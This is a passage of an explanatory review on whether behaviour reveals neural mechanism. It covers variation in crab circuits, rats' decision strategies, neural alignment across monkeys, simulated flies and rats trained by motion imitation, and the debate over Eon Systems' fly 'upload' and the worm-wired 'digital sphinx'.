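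Acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed 15 stomach circuits to fluid from pH 5.5 to pH 10.4, starting from a normal 7.8. The rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, even though ion channels are sensitive to changes in that range. The circuits differed at the extremes. Two became weak or silent at pH 5.5, but at pH 10.4 one was slow and weak while the other had a strong three-phase rhythm.

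These experiments show that the circuits differed internally, but not exactly how. Both teams inferred that variation in channels and synapses caused the differences, but neither measured it in the circuits that failed. An animal's history can matter too. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs caught after the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012. Their rhythm ran at a normal speed at cool temperatures, but it didn't stop until 36–37°C, a higher temperature than the researchers had seen it stop at in previous years.

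Hidden differences also appear in living animals. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that when living crabs were warmed, their heartbeats became irregular at different temperatures. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports that the same nerve injury impaired some animals' behaviour more than others' because their synapses differed.

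Even a single circuit may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms under different conditions. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built models that kept the three-phase rhythm over a range of temperatures. As the models warmed, the rhythm gradually came to depend on different currents.

### Rats that solve one task in different ways

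Crab circuits mostly differ in the amounts of their parts, but rats can differ in something closer to an algorithm. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats to respond to 1.3-second streams of randomly timed tones, about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In others, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The same sounds could require opposite responses, so a cue before each trial indicated which rule applied. Most rats learned the task in two to five months.

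To succeed, a rat must add up the relevant evidence and ignore the rest. Pagan and colleagues treated the activity of all the recorded neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a rat listened, the point moved along a nearly straight line, and its position predicted which way the rat would turn.

Each tone pushes the point in some direction **i**, which may lead partly off the line. Interactions between the neurons then bring it back, though not necessarily to where it started. The net movement along the line is **s** · **i**, the sum of the products of the matching entries in the two lists of numbers. The selection vector **s** gives how much a push in each direction eventually counts towards the choice. A tone must have more effect when its feature is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I), so

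**s**ᴿ · **i**ᴿ − **s**ᴵ · **i**ᴵ > 0

If Δ is the difference between the two contexts and a bar is their average, the left side equals

**s̄** · Δ**i** + Δ**s** · **ī**

A brain can therefore change the input, the way its neurons process the input, or both. Pagan and colleagues also divided changes in the input into those along the choice line and those at right angles to it, giving three basic solutions. Every network that fits their assumptions uses one of these solutions or a mixture of them.

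In the following example, the first number in each pair is the direction along the choice line, and the second is one other direction.

| Solution | Push **i**, irrelevant → relevant | Selection vector **s**, irrelevant → relevant | Immediate movement along the line | Final movement along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change of input | (0, 0) → (1, 0) | (1, 1) in both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
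| Indirect change of input | (0, 0) → (0, 1) | (1, 1) in both | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Change of selection | (0, 1) in both | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

All three solutions end with the relevant tone moving the point by 1 and the irrelevant tone not moving it. But with a direct change of input, the difference between the tones' effects appears immediately, while in the other two solutions it takes time to develop.

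The team recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and estimated how quickly this difference appeared. The speed varied widely between rats that all performed well, and even within a single rat, which might process location one way and pitch another.

Pagan and colleagues used this to predict behaviour. If the difference develops slowly, it has no time to appear after a tone just before the decision, so the rule should change the influence of early tones more than that of late ones. If the difference appears immediately, the rule should change the influence of early and late tones equally. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (*r* = −0.73, with one point per rat for each of the two features). The neural measure used tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural measure used tones from the second half, so the correlation could not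 result from using the same tones for both.

The sample of seven rats is small, and the analysis cannot distinguish an indirect change of input from a change of selection, so the crucial change could happen inside the frontal cortex or before signals reach it. But the result shows that a more detailed measure of behaviour can provide evidence about mechanism, because the influence of tones at different moments partly reveals a difference between rats that the percentage of correct choices hides.

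Comparing average brain activity would not have distinguished the three solutions. An influential earlier study of monkeys doing a similar task found that artificial networks trained on the task showed activity like the monkeys'. Those networks appeared to rely on a change of selection, so this became the leading explanation of how the brain does it. Pagan and colleagues built networks that used each of the three solutions and found that all of them produced similar average activity, so the resemblance found in the earlier study did not favour any of them.

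### Shared activity across animals

Other experiments have found very similar brain activity in animals doing the same thing. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Safaie, Chang and colleagues compared recordings from three monkeys that moved a handle from a central position to one of eight targets. Nobody can match individual neurons between monkeys, so the team compared patterns of activity across all the neurons recorded in each monkey.

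They first used principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. They kept ten per session, which captured about 60% of the variation. They then aligned pairs of sessions from different monkeys with canonical correlation analysis. If X and Y are the two sets of ten signals, this method finds weights **a** and **b** that make the combined signals **a**ᵀX and **b**ᵀY as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They scored each pair of sessions by averaging the four highest correlations.

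Pairing sessions from different monkeys gave 126 comparisons, using 12 sessions from one monkey, six from another and three from the third. The scores were nearly as high as those from comparing two sets of trials within a single session.

A method that searches for correlations will find some in almost any data, so Safaie and colleagues ran several controls. Scores were much lower when they shuffled the targets and used randomly chosen periods of activity. They were also lower for artificial data that had the same overall statistics as the recordings but were otherwise random. Neural activity was more alike in two monkeys doing the same task than in one monkey doing two related tasks.

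The shared activity also contained detailed information about movement. A program trained to predict one monkey's hand movements from its aligned activity predicted a second monkey's movements almost as well as a program trained on that monkey, though the difference was statistically significant.

The monkeys' brain activity was already similar while they were waiting to move, before signals from a moving arm could have made it so. Safaie and colleagues also found this similarity among four mice that pulled a joystick, both in the motor cortex and in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The mice moved less consistently than the monkeys, and their similarity scores were lower.

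However, alignment can hide differences in mechanism. Only silencing a unit could tell apart the two linear systems described earlier, yet canonical correlation analysis would give them a perfect score of 1, because the matrix T converts one system's activity exactly into the other's.

The method also ignores some of the activity, because the ten combinations leave out about 40% of the variation and the score uses only the four best matches. The team matched trials by target but otherwise ordered them randomly, so the score mostly reflects activity that repeats whenever an animal reaches for the same target. It would not measure how each brain responds to an unexpected push.

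### How parts can vary while dynamics stay the same

The crab and monkey findings are compatible because many different sets of parts can produce the same activity. For example, if the timing of a burst depended only on the ratio of two currents, both currents could be six times larger in one animal than in another without changing the timing. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* describes such relationships in crabs, where the messenger RNA levels for certain pairs of channels vary severalfold but remain in proportion.

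*Optimization and variability can coexist* modelled the crab circuit with 20 adjustable quantities and calculated how quickly the rhythm moved away from its target when these quantities changed together in different combinations. The sensitivities were spread almost evenly over many powers of ten. Many combinations therefore have far less effect on the rhythm than the few most important ones, so animals can differ a lot without any visible change in the rhythm.

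Neuron shape can be another such difference. Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, found that the branches of one type of crab neuron varied greatly in length and layout between animals. Yet within each neuron, a key electrical property of the responses varied by only about 4% between sites near and far from the cell body. The branching details therefore had little effect on how these signals reached the cell body.

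The rat results are harder to reconcile with the monkey results, because the rats differed from one another in their dynamics as well as their parts. Still, in every rat, activity moved along a fairly straight line as the animal gathered evidence, and the line pointed in almost the same direction under both rules. The rats differed in how the rule controlled which tones moved activity along that line. Measuring the response to single tones revealed these differences, whereas comparing average activity would mostly detect the shared line.

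The tasks and brain regions also differed. Motor cortex is closely involved in controlling the arm, and monkeys' arms work in much the same way, so similar movements leave less room for activity there to differ between monkeys. Safaie and colleagues expected less similarity in regions such as the frontal cortex, and suggested that animals might use different hidden strategies in cognitive tasks. *Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment* (2025) still described it as an open question whether the similarity extends to areas such as the visual cortex.

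Safaie and colleagues think that animals of the same species share dynamics because their genes guide brain development along similar lines, without specifying every synapse. To check that similar behaviour alone does not guarantee similar dynamics, they trained artificial networks to produce the monkeys' reaching movements, and penalised some of them for activity that aligned with a previously trained network's. The penalised networks still reached accurately, but their activity was less similar. When two monkeys move alike, their common ancestry is another reason to expect similar brain activity. An artificial agent trained to copy a monkey has no such ancestry, so matching behaviour is weaker evidence that it works like a monkey.

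## Virtual animals trained to copy recorded movement

Some artificial agents now copy animals' movements closely, and the internal activity of one simulated rat resembles activity in real rats' brains. How much that resemblance means depends on how researchers make such agents and how much of it they build in.

The work usually starts with pose tracking. Software finds a fixed set of body points, such as the head and the tips of the legs, in every frame of a video. This turns the video into a list of coordinates over time.

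### Predicting a fly's next movement

Researchers can use behaviour cloning on video alone if they count the visible movement as the action. The agent then learns to predict how a fly's pose will change by the next frame. In *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting*, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to make these predictions for groups of about nine flies. Their full dataset covers 1,400 flies, with 19 tracked points on each.

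The network receives estimates of what a fly could sense, such as the distance to the nearest fly in each direction and whether it is touching another fly. It uses these to predict changes in the fly's position, heading, legs and wings. To simulate a group, a program applies the predicted changes to every fly, works out what each would now sense, and repeats. The simulation contains no muscles, forces or collisions.

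The simulated flies chased one another and moved their legs in a tripod gait. They spent 7% of the time extending one wing, as courting males do when they sing, compared with 6% for the real flies. But Eyjolfsdottir and Branson also trained classifiers to tell real movement from simulated movement, and these did better than chance for every version of the model.

A model can predict the next frame well and still behave unrealistically. Flies often sit still, so a model that always predicts no movement gets a decent score. In one version, the network gave a single best guess for each change and was trained to minimise the average absolute error. The guess that minimises this error is the median, which is zero for any body part that stays still more than half the time. Its simulated flies mostly stood still, even when others walked through them. The realistic version assigned probabilities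 to a range of possible changes in the fly's speed, heading and wings, and the simulation picked among them at random. *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling* (2020), which tested earlier models of fly behaviour, argued for judging such models by many measures.

Eyjolfsdottir and Branson also trained simple classifiers to identify facts about each fly from the networks' internal activity, such as which of its neurons the experimenters had artificially activated. The classifiers did slightly better on the network whose simulated flies mostly stood still than on the one whose flies moved realistically. So a network can contain plenty of information about flies and still imitate them badly.

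The two researchers aim to describe the fly's algorithm, meaning what it must compute given what it can sense. They see this as complementing models of how neurons carry out the computation. They consider it an open question whether studying such networks will yield scientific insight.

### Giving the agent a body

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a virtual body for an agent to move, based on microscope images of a dissected female fly. The body has 67 rigid parts and 102 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Simulated motors turn the joints, and others make the feet and mouth stick to surfaces. Sensors measure joint positions, ground contact and the body's motion, and two simulated eyes provide low-resolution vision.

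The next step is to find joint angles that reproduce the recorded poses. The team used videos of walking flies taken from above, with 13 tracked points on each fly. For every frame, they searched for the joint angles **q** that minimise

Σᵢ ‖**s**ᵢ(**q**) − **s**ᵢ\*‖² + λ‖**q** − **q**₀‖²

Here **s**ᵢ\* is the recorded position of point *i*, and **s**ᵢ(**q**) is where that point would be if the model's joints had the angles **q**. Thirteen points do not determine all the angles, so the second term, which has a small weight λ, favours poses close to the normal standing pose **q**₀. An overhead camera can't measure height, so the team assumed that the body stayed at a constant height and added an arc to each leg swing based on a separate side-view video. The agent therefore copies movement that is partly assumed.

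A physics simulator called MuJoCo then calculates how the body moves under gravity, friction, air resistance and the forces from its motors. The reward depends on how closely this movement matches the recording. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a simulated rat with a reward of five terms. In the table, Δ is the difference between the simulated rat and the recorded one.

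| What the term measures | Formula |
|---|---|
| Position of the centre of mass along the ground | exp(−100Δ²) |
| Speed at which the joints turn | exp(−0.1Δ²) |
| Positions of the paws and other extremities | exp(−400Δ²) |
| Orientation of the body | exp(−2Δ²) |
| Force used by the motors | −0.015 × average squared force |

The constants set how strict each comparison is. An error in paw position counts as much as an error twice as large in the centre of mass, because 400Δ² equals 100(2Δ)². The last term discourages unnecessary force, and none of the terms refers to neurons.

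The agent's policy is a neural network that receives the sensor readings and a target. For the fly, the target is the desired change in the body's position and orientation, and for the rat it is usually the real animal's movement over the next tenth of a second. The policy sends signals to the motors, the simulator calculates the resulting movement, and the new sensor readings go back to the policy. Training adds random variation to the policy's actions. A second network estimates how much reward will follow, and actions that lead to more reward than estimated become more likely. The fly needed about a billion simulation steps to learn to walk.

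This closed loop distinguishes motion imitation from basic behaviour cloning in an important way. A cloned agent trains only on situations that the real animal was in, so a small error can take it into a situation it has never encountered. In motion imitation, the agent's errors affect what it senses next during training, and it earns more reward if it corrects them.

### What the simulated fly learned

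Vaxenburg and colleagues trained the walking policy on about 13,000 snippets of walking, lasting 64 minutes in total, and tested it on 3,200 others. The median error in orientation was 4°. The reported median error in position, 0.4 cm, is longer than the fly's 0.3 cm body and is probably a misprint. The simulated fly kept an average of 3.9 legs on the ground at 1 cm per second and 3.1 at 4 cm per second, much like real flies, and the relative timing of its legs also agreed well with theirs. It took shorter steps on the inside of a turn, as real flies do, but unlike them it adjusted its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

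The team had no measurements of when real flies' feet stick to the ground, so they left this out of the reward. The virtual fly still learned to make its feet stick while they were on the ground. In a separate test in which it had to climb over a bump, it used its left and right feet unequally, a small case of degeneracy that the team put down to a lack of constraints.

For flight, the team used 216 trajectories for training and 56 for testing, all from a larger species, *Drosophila hydei*. The median error was 0.25 mm in position and less than 5° in orientation. The reward did not depend on how the real flies had moved their wings, yet the simulated wings moved similarly.

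That similarity was partly built in. A fixed pattern generator supplied the wing beat of a hovering fly from a stored table, and the policy added corrections that training kept small. Real flies changed their wing-beat frequency by up to 40 Hz during manoeuvres. The design limited the simulated fly's frequency to within about 11 Hz of 218 Hz, and the simulated fly changed it by no more than about 10 Hz.

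The simulated fly therefore has a clock for flying because its designers gave it one. Its walking policy has no memory or built-in rhythm, but it still steps in a regular gait when told to go straight at a constant speed, a command that does not specify when to move each leg. The rhythm must come from the policy's responses to the changing state of the body, so when walking, the simulated fly is more like the relay fly than the clock fly. The team ruled out an internal rhythm by choosing a network without feedback connections, so this result is not evidence about how real flies walk. A recurrent network might have learned to produce the same steps with an internal rhythm.

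Vaxenburg and colleagues write that the networks controlling their simulated fly are "not intended as exact models of the ventral nerve cord", although both convert general commands into detailed motor signals. They warn that the signals sent to the simulated motors have no clear biological meaning, because muscles work differently, and recommend interpreting only the turning forces at the joints. They did not compare the networks' activity with recordings from flies' neurons. They suggest that future work could combine the simulated body with networks based on a connectome.

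The same method works for very different animals. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a free toolkit and applies it to a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. One program fits tracked points to a body model, and another trains a policy to make the body follow the resulting movements. Training takes 6 to 20 hours, depending on the graphics processor. The rat's policy was trained on five-second clips, but in about 40% of attempts it followed unseen recordings for at least two minutes before drifting too far from them.

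Zhang and colleagues used the same general network design for a worm and a rat, whose nervous systems are very different. A policy's success in copying an animal is therefore weak evidence that its internal organisation resembles the animal's, although Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting policies as biologically plausible.

### A simulated rat and real rats' brains

Researchers need to record neurons as well as movement to find out whether imitation can reveal anything about the brain. Aldarondo and colleagues filmed freely moving rats with six cameras and made 607 hours of neural recordings, from the motor cortex in three rats and from the movement-related part of the striatum in three others. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2025) that a software bug had led them to exclude many cells. The corrected analysis includes 2,654 probable neurons in the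 striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change.

The team trained the simulated rat on about 840 five-second clips, then had it imitate the entire recording. This gave them both the network's activity and a real brain's activity during almost the same movements. The program reset the simulated rat whenever it strayed too far from the real one, and the team excluded the moments around each reset from the analysis.

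They proposed that both brain regions help to compute inverse dynamics, which means working out what forces will take the body from its current state to a desired one. Consider a weight of mass *m* at the end of a light rod of length *l*, hanging from a joint. If the rod is at an angle θ from vertical and the desired angular acceleration is *a*, the joint must supply a turning force of

*ml*²*a* + *mgl* sin θ

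where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the mass doubles the force needed for exactly the same movement, so a description of the movement alone leaves out something that the controller has to take into account. In a whole body, moving one part also pushes on the others, which makes the calculation much harder. The simulated rat's policy has to solve this problem because it receives a desired movement and must produce forces.

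### Comparing the network with neurons

For each neuron, the team tried to predict the number of spikes in every 20-millisecond interval. Their statistical model had the form

log λ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ*x*ₖ

where λ is the expected number of spikes and the *x*ₖ are features that might explain them. In some versions, the features were measurements of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, the positions of body parts, their speeds, or forces estimated by the simulator. In others, they were the activities of units in one layer of the simulated rat's network. The team fitted the weights β on part of the recording and scored the predictions on the rest, taking as a baseline a model that always predicts the neuron's average firing rate.

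Among the movement measurements, the rat's pose gave the best predictions. The network did significantly better in both regions, and its best single-layer predictions came from the first layer of its decoder, the part that combines the desired movement with the current state of the body. For most of the neurons the team could classify, the best network layer beat the best movement measurement (*p* < 0.001), even though the movement measurements came from the real rat and the simulated rat's movements differed slightly from them.

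The network had an apparent advantage because it received information about where the real rat was about to move. That information alone can't explain how well the decoder's first layer predicted the neurons, because the network's raw inputs contain the same information and predicted them less well. Something about how the network transformed its inputs must have helped.

The team also calculated a representational similarity score. A program sorted the rats' movements into 100 types of behaviour. For each type, the team averaged the activity of all the neurons recorded in a session, then measured how far apart these averages were for every pair of behaviours. They did the same for the network and compared the two sets of distances. If brain activity differs greatly between walking and rearing but is similar for walking and sniffing, a matching network should show the same pattern. The network's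 distances matched the brain's better than distances based on movement measurements did.

Networks that imitated the rats better also tended to match the brain better. Differences in imitation reward accounted for 51% and 44% of the variation in similarity for the two brain regions when the team averaged across rats, and for 34% and 18% when they treated each rat separately. Behavioural fit was therefore some evidence of neural similarity among these networks, but they all learned the same task in similar ways, so the relationship may not hold for agents in general. For example, Safaie and colleagues' artificial networks could still reach accurately after a penalty had made their activity less alike.

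### Is it inverse dynamics?

A network might predict neural activity better than movement measurements do just because it combines those measurements in more complicated ways. Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that some combination of the measurements should predict the activity equally well. They argue that their network found such a combination by learning how forces move the body.

To test this, they trained other networks on data from the simulated rat. A forward model predicted the body's next state from its current state and the motor signals, and a sequential model predicted future states from past ones. Both could also combine their inputs in complicated ways, but neither predicted the activity of single neurons better than the original network, and neither matched the pattern of distances between behaviours as well. These results count against the idea that any complicated network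 would do. The test was not perfectly fair because the alternatives learned from labelled examples while the original learned by trial and reward, and the team noted that reinforcement learning might have given the alternatives different internal activity.

They also trained policies to control bodies with the wrong mass, from half to twice the normal total, or with a head that was too light or too heavy. The target movements stayed the same, but the forces needed to produce them changed. Many of the resulting networks predicted neural activity less well, and some had lower similarity scores. This fits the idea that a real rat's brain activity reflects the dynamics of its body. But changing the mass often made the imitation worse too, and poorer imitators generally matched the brain less closely, so the wrong mass may not have been the direct cause.

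The policy that controls the simulated rat compresses the desired movement into 60 numbers and adds random variation to each. It learned to vary some of them more than others, depending on the behaviour. When the team spread the variation evenly, or gave the most variation to the numbers that normally had the least and vice versa, the simulated rat imitated less accurately and failed more often, even though the total amount of noise was the same. Neural activity in real rats showed a similar pattern of variability across behaviours. The team did not disrupt this pattern in real rats, so the experiment shows that it helps the simulated rat but not whether it helps real ones.

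The results support the claim that activity in both regions reflects inverse dynamics better than it reflects the alternatives the team tested. They do not show that the network and the brain compute inverse dynamics in the same way.

The methods of comparison are one reason for this. If a matrix T mixes the activities of the network's units, as in the linear systems described earlier, the weights β can change to compensate, so an ordinary regression would predict every neuron equally well from the mixed units. The team's regression simplified the features and penalised large weights, which makes some mixtures easier to use than others, but it still didn't pair each unit with a neuron.

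The similarity score has the same limitation. The team measured the distance between two average activity patterns, **x** and **y**, with a cross-validated version of

*d*² = (**x** − **y**)ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − **y**)

where Σ describes the noise in the activity. If T mixes the units and their noise together, Σ becomes TΣTᵀ, every T cancels, and all the distances stay the same. Two networks whose units inhibit each other in completely different ways could therefore have identical scores.

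The team tried several network designs, including decoders with and without feedback connections, and all gave qualitatively similar neural results. These designs must process information differently, since only those with feedback can carry information from one moment to the next within the network. Because they scored similarly, the comparison did not show which design is closer to the brain. The same kind of network also gave the best predictions for both the striatum and the motor cortex, although the two regions differ in anatomy and in their place in the motor system. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists the level of anatomical detail that body and network models need as an open problem.

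A region's activity may also reflect inverse dynamics even though the animal does not need that region to move. Aldarondo and colleagues point out that such activity could support learning instead, and cite Kawai and colleagues, who found that motor cortex was necessary for learning a motor skill but not for performing it afterwards. Recordings alone cannot show whether a region is needed for movement or supports learning, however well a network predicts the recorded activity.

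## A worm's wiring made to walk a fly's body

In March 2026, a video posted by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, spread widely online. It shows a virtual fly that seemed to run on a copy of a real fly's brain. The fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself, and eats. Next to it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". The announcement, which Human Progress reposted, described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". On 8 March, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

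Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and needed only four things: the graph of connections between neurons, connection strengths set by synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple model of how a neuron fires. Andregg took this as a sign of how much information the wiring holds. Neither this post nor Eon's later technical description explains how the company got the 91% figure.

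Some readers accepted the claim. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), a post on an economics blog, noted that the fly behaved in a reasonably fly-like way and that Eon had not yet published the work. It added that "this is not a simulation", because the virtual world was activating the fly's sensors and its neurons were responding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the project with earlier ones that used reinforcement learning "instead of actual brain data".

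### How Eon's fly works

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system as a combination of existing models. The brain came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. It has about 140,000 neurons with FlyWire's connections. Each neuron accumulates charge from its inputs, gradually loses it, and fires a spike if the charge reaches a threshold. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves in the same physics simulator that Vaxenburg and colleagues used.

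Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. If the fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model, and if virtual dust has built up on the antennae, it activates touch neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. One type sets the forward speed, two others steer, and another starts grooming.

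These neurons send commands such as "faster" or "turn left" to controllers that move the legs. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so Eon's fly also relied on training to copy recorded movement, despite the contrast The Decoder drew. Eon's model includes none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that help turn such commands into leg movements in a real fly. It also uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body.

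Eon Systems compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The company admitted that the activity in the fly's visual system was "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour. It also acknowledged that the results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the entire brain model by making the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Eon's video would look much the same, because the controllers supply the movements. The essay also cites a video published with NeuroMechFly that shows similar behaviour without a connectome. Eon's wiring may well produce meaningful activity, but Eon's video can't show whether it does.

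*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild part of the system. The hobbyist had hoped that the sugar-sensing neurons were making the fly walk towards food, but the rebuilt fly walked because the program directly stimulated a neuron that triggers forward walking. The hobbyist believed that Eon's version did the same, but Eon had not released the code for the complete system.

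Eon's staff partly conceded the point about the name. Andregg told *The Verge* that uploading was not binary and had different levels. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and preferred "digital twin" or "embodied model". In the same article, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who had worked on the virtual fly body of Vaxenburg and colleagues, said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

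### The digital sphinx

A University of Washington team led by Bing Brunton and John Tuthill had already begun an experiment that made a similar point. Brunton knew from reviewing grant applications that many groups wanted to connect connectomes to simulated bodies. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Brunton said that many researchers, including Brunton's own lab, check their models against behaviour because cameras make it easy to measure. Explaining why this could go wrong took a lot of technical detail, so the team looked for an absurd example. Brunton said the wiring "could be a random matrix", so the team could just as well use a worm's.

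In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly's body a model of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that moves by wriggling. The model includes all 302 of the worm's neurons. As in the fly models, synapse counts and transmitters set the strength and sign of each connection. Most of these neurons do not fire spikes in real worms, so the team gave them smoothly varying activity. Training never changed the connections or the neurons' properties.

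Information travels around the sphinx in a loop:

1. The fly's body produces 148 signals, which report the angles of its legs and body and how those angles are changing.
2. The program limits each signal to a fixed range and sends random mixtures of them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might receive a mixture of knee angles.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's wiring and reaches its motor neurons, which would normally drive the muscles of the worm's body.
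4. An artificial network, the motor decoder, converts the motor neurons' activity into turning forces for 42 motors in the fly's six legs. Within the network, the information passes through a bottleneck of just 16 numbers.
5. The legs move, which changes the 148 signals.

The team trained the decoder by motion imitation, using recordings of real flies walking and the MIMIC-MJX toolkit. They described the resulting movement as highly realistic in its joint angles and leg coordination. They supported this with a video and example traces but gave no average error, so it is hard to say exactly how closely the movement matched that of real flies.

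However, the mechanism is clearly different from a fly's. A fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's nervous system, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is "scientifically meaningless" and reveals nothing about either animal.

The sphinx isn't a replica of Eon's fly, and the two depend on training in different places.

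| | Eon's fly | Digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | about 140,000 neurons from a fly's brain | 302 neurons from a worm |
| From body to wiring | the team picked sensory neurons suited to each event | random mixtures of body signals |
| From wiring to legs | a few neurons, with effects set by hand, steer walking controllers | a decoder converts motor neuron activity into forces |
| What learned to walk | the controllers, before Eon attached the brain | the decoder, while attached to the worm's wiring |

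The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but the company says it chose the mappings by hand. In both accounts, a trained network produces the leg movements.

### Why almost any wiring might work

Only the decoder changes during training, so it contains everything the sphinx learns about walking. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected recurrent network could work as well as the worm's wiring. They compare the sphinx to reservoir computing, a technique in which engineers leave a recurrent network's connections fixed, often at random values, and train only the part that reads its activity.

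Consider a leg that swings back and forth and sends the signal sin(ω*t*) into a fixed network, where ω sets the speed of the rhythm and *t* is time. In this network, unit 1 follows the signal exactly and unit 2 lags a quarter of a cycle behind it. If a second leg has to move a quarter of a cycle after the first, the decoder can simply copy unit 2. Now suppose someone rewires the network so that unit 2 lags by only a twelfth of a cycle, or 30°. The decoder can produce exactly the same movement by doubling unit 2's activity and subtracting √3 times unit 1's:

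2 sin(ω*t* − 30°) − √3 sin(ω*t*) = sin(ω*t* − 90°)

Reinforcement learning would find these new weights by trial and error, and no one could tell from the second leg's movement that the wiring had changed. Anderson's mimicry argument relied on the same kind of compensation, but Anderson had to construct it by hand.

A fixed network has to preserve enough information about the body and respond to it in sufficiently varied ways. If both units followed the first leg exactly, for example, no weighted sum of them would produce the delay. But a huge number of networks could meet these conditions, and most of them would be unrelated to flies.

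A trained interface is a network that learns to connect a model's wiring to its body or task. The more flexible the interface, the less the behaviour depends on the details of the wiring. Only the sphinx's motor interface was trained; its sensory interface was random. Brunton and colleagues warn that also training the connections inside the connectome would make the problem worse, since it would give the system more ways to compensate for unrealistic parts.

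### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews on 17 August 2026. The editors judged the evidence for its basic claim "solid" but asked for more analysis. The published version is the unrevised preprint, so it does not address the reviewers' comments.

The reviewers' most important criticism of *The digital sphinx* is that the team did not test the claim that a random network would work as well as the worm's wiring. One review suggests replacing the wiring with a random network, shuffling its connections, or substituting another simple system. Without these controls, the claim is a prediction, though reservoir computing theory makes it plausible. The omission is awkward because the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that the sphinx should prompt other researchers to run this kind of control.

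Two reviewers suspected that the worm's wiring might be contributing to the walking. Worms wriggle rhythmically, and biologists think that rhythm-generating circuits also drive walking in flies. The decoder could have found a rhythm in the worm's circuits and learned to convert it into steps. One reviewer added that how the decoder did this might help explain how a nervous system turns a simple rhythm into coordinated leg movements.

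The activity of the worm's neurons rose and fell with the steps, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to rhythmic signals from the legs. This explanation is credible because the simulated fly of Vaxenburg and colleagues walked regularly without an internal rhythm. The worm's wiring might therefore do little more than pass on scrambled information about the legs. The team could test this by replacing the body's signals with constant ones and checking whether the worm's neurons kept their rhythm.

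The reviewers also asked whether walking was too easy a test. Copying a short stretch of movement may take little computation, and many kinds of circuit can generate a rhythm. One reviewer expected the worm's wiring to do worse at behaviours such as navigating by sight. If that is right, the sphinx is a stronger warning about models that only walk than about models that do many things. Researchers would also have a reason to test models on behaviours that most wrong models fail to reproduce.

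The third reviewer asked the hardest question: if the team had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, could anyone have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful? Brunton and colleagues knew that the sphinx was wrong because they had built it from a worm's wiring, not because of anything it did. If they had used a fly's wiring instead, the same training could have produced the same walking, and the result would have looked far more convincing.

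Examining the trained model would help only if researchers compared the effects of silencing particular neurons in the model with the effects in real flies. They could do this if the model used a fly's wiring, but not if it used a worm's. Silencing some of the worm's neurons would probably disrupt the sphinx's walking, because the decoder has learned to rely on them, but that would not show that those neurons have anything to do with walking in an animal. In the example with two units, silencing unit 2 stops the second leg in the original network. In the rewired network, the leg keeps moving but with the wrong timing. Both effects depend on the weights the decoder learned.

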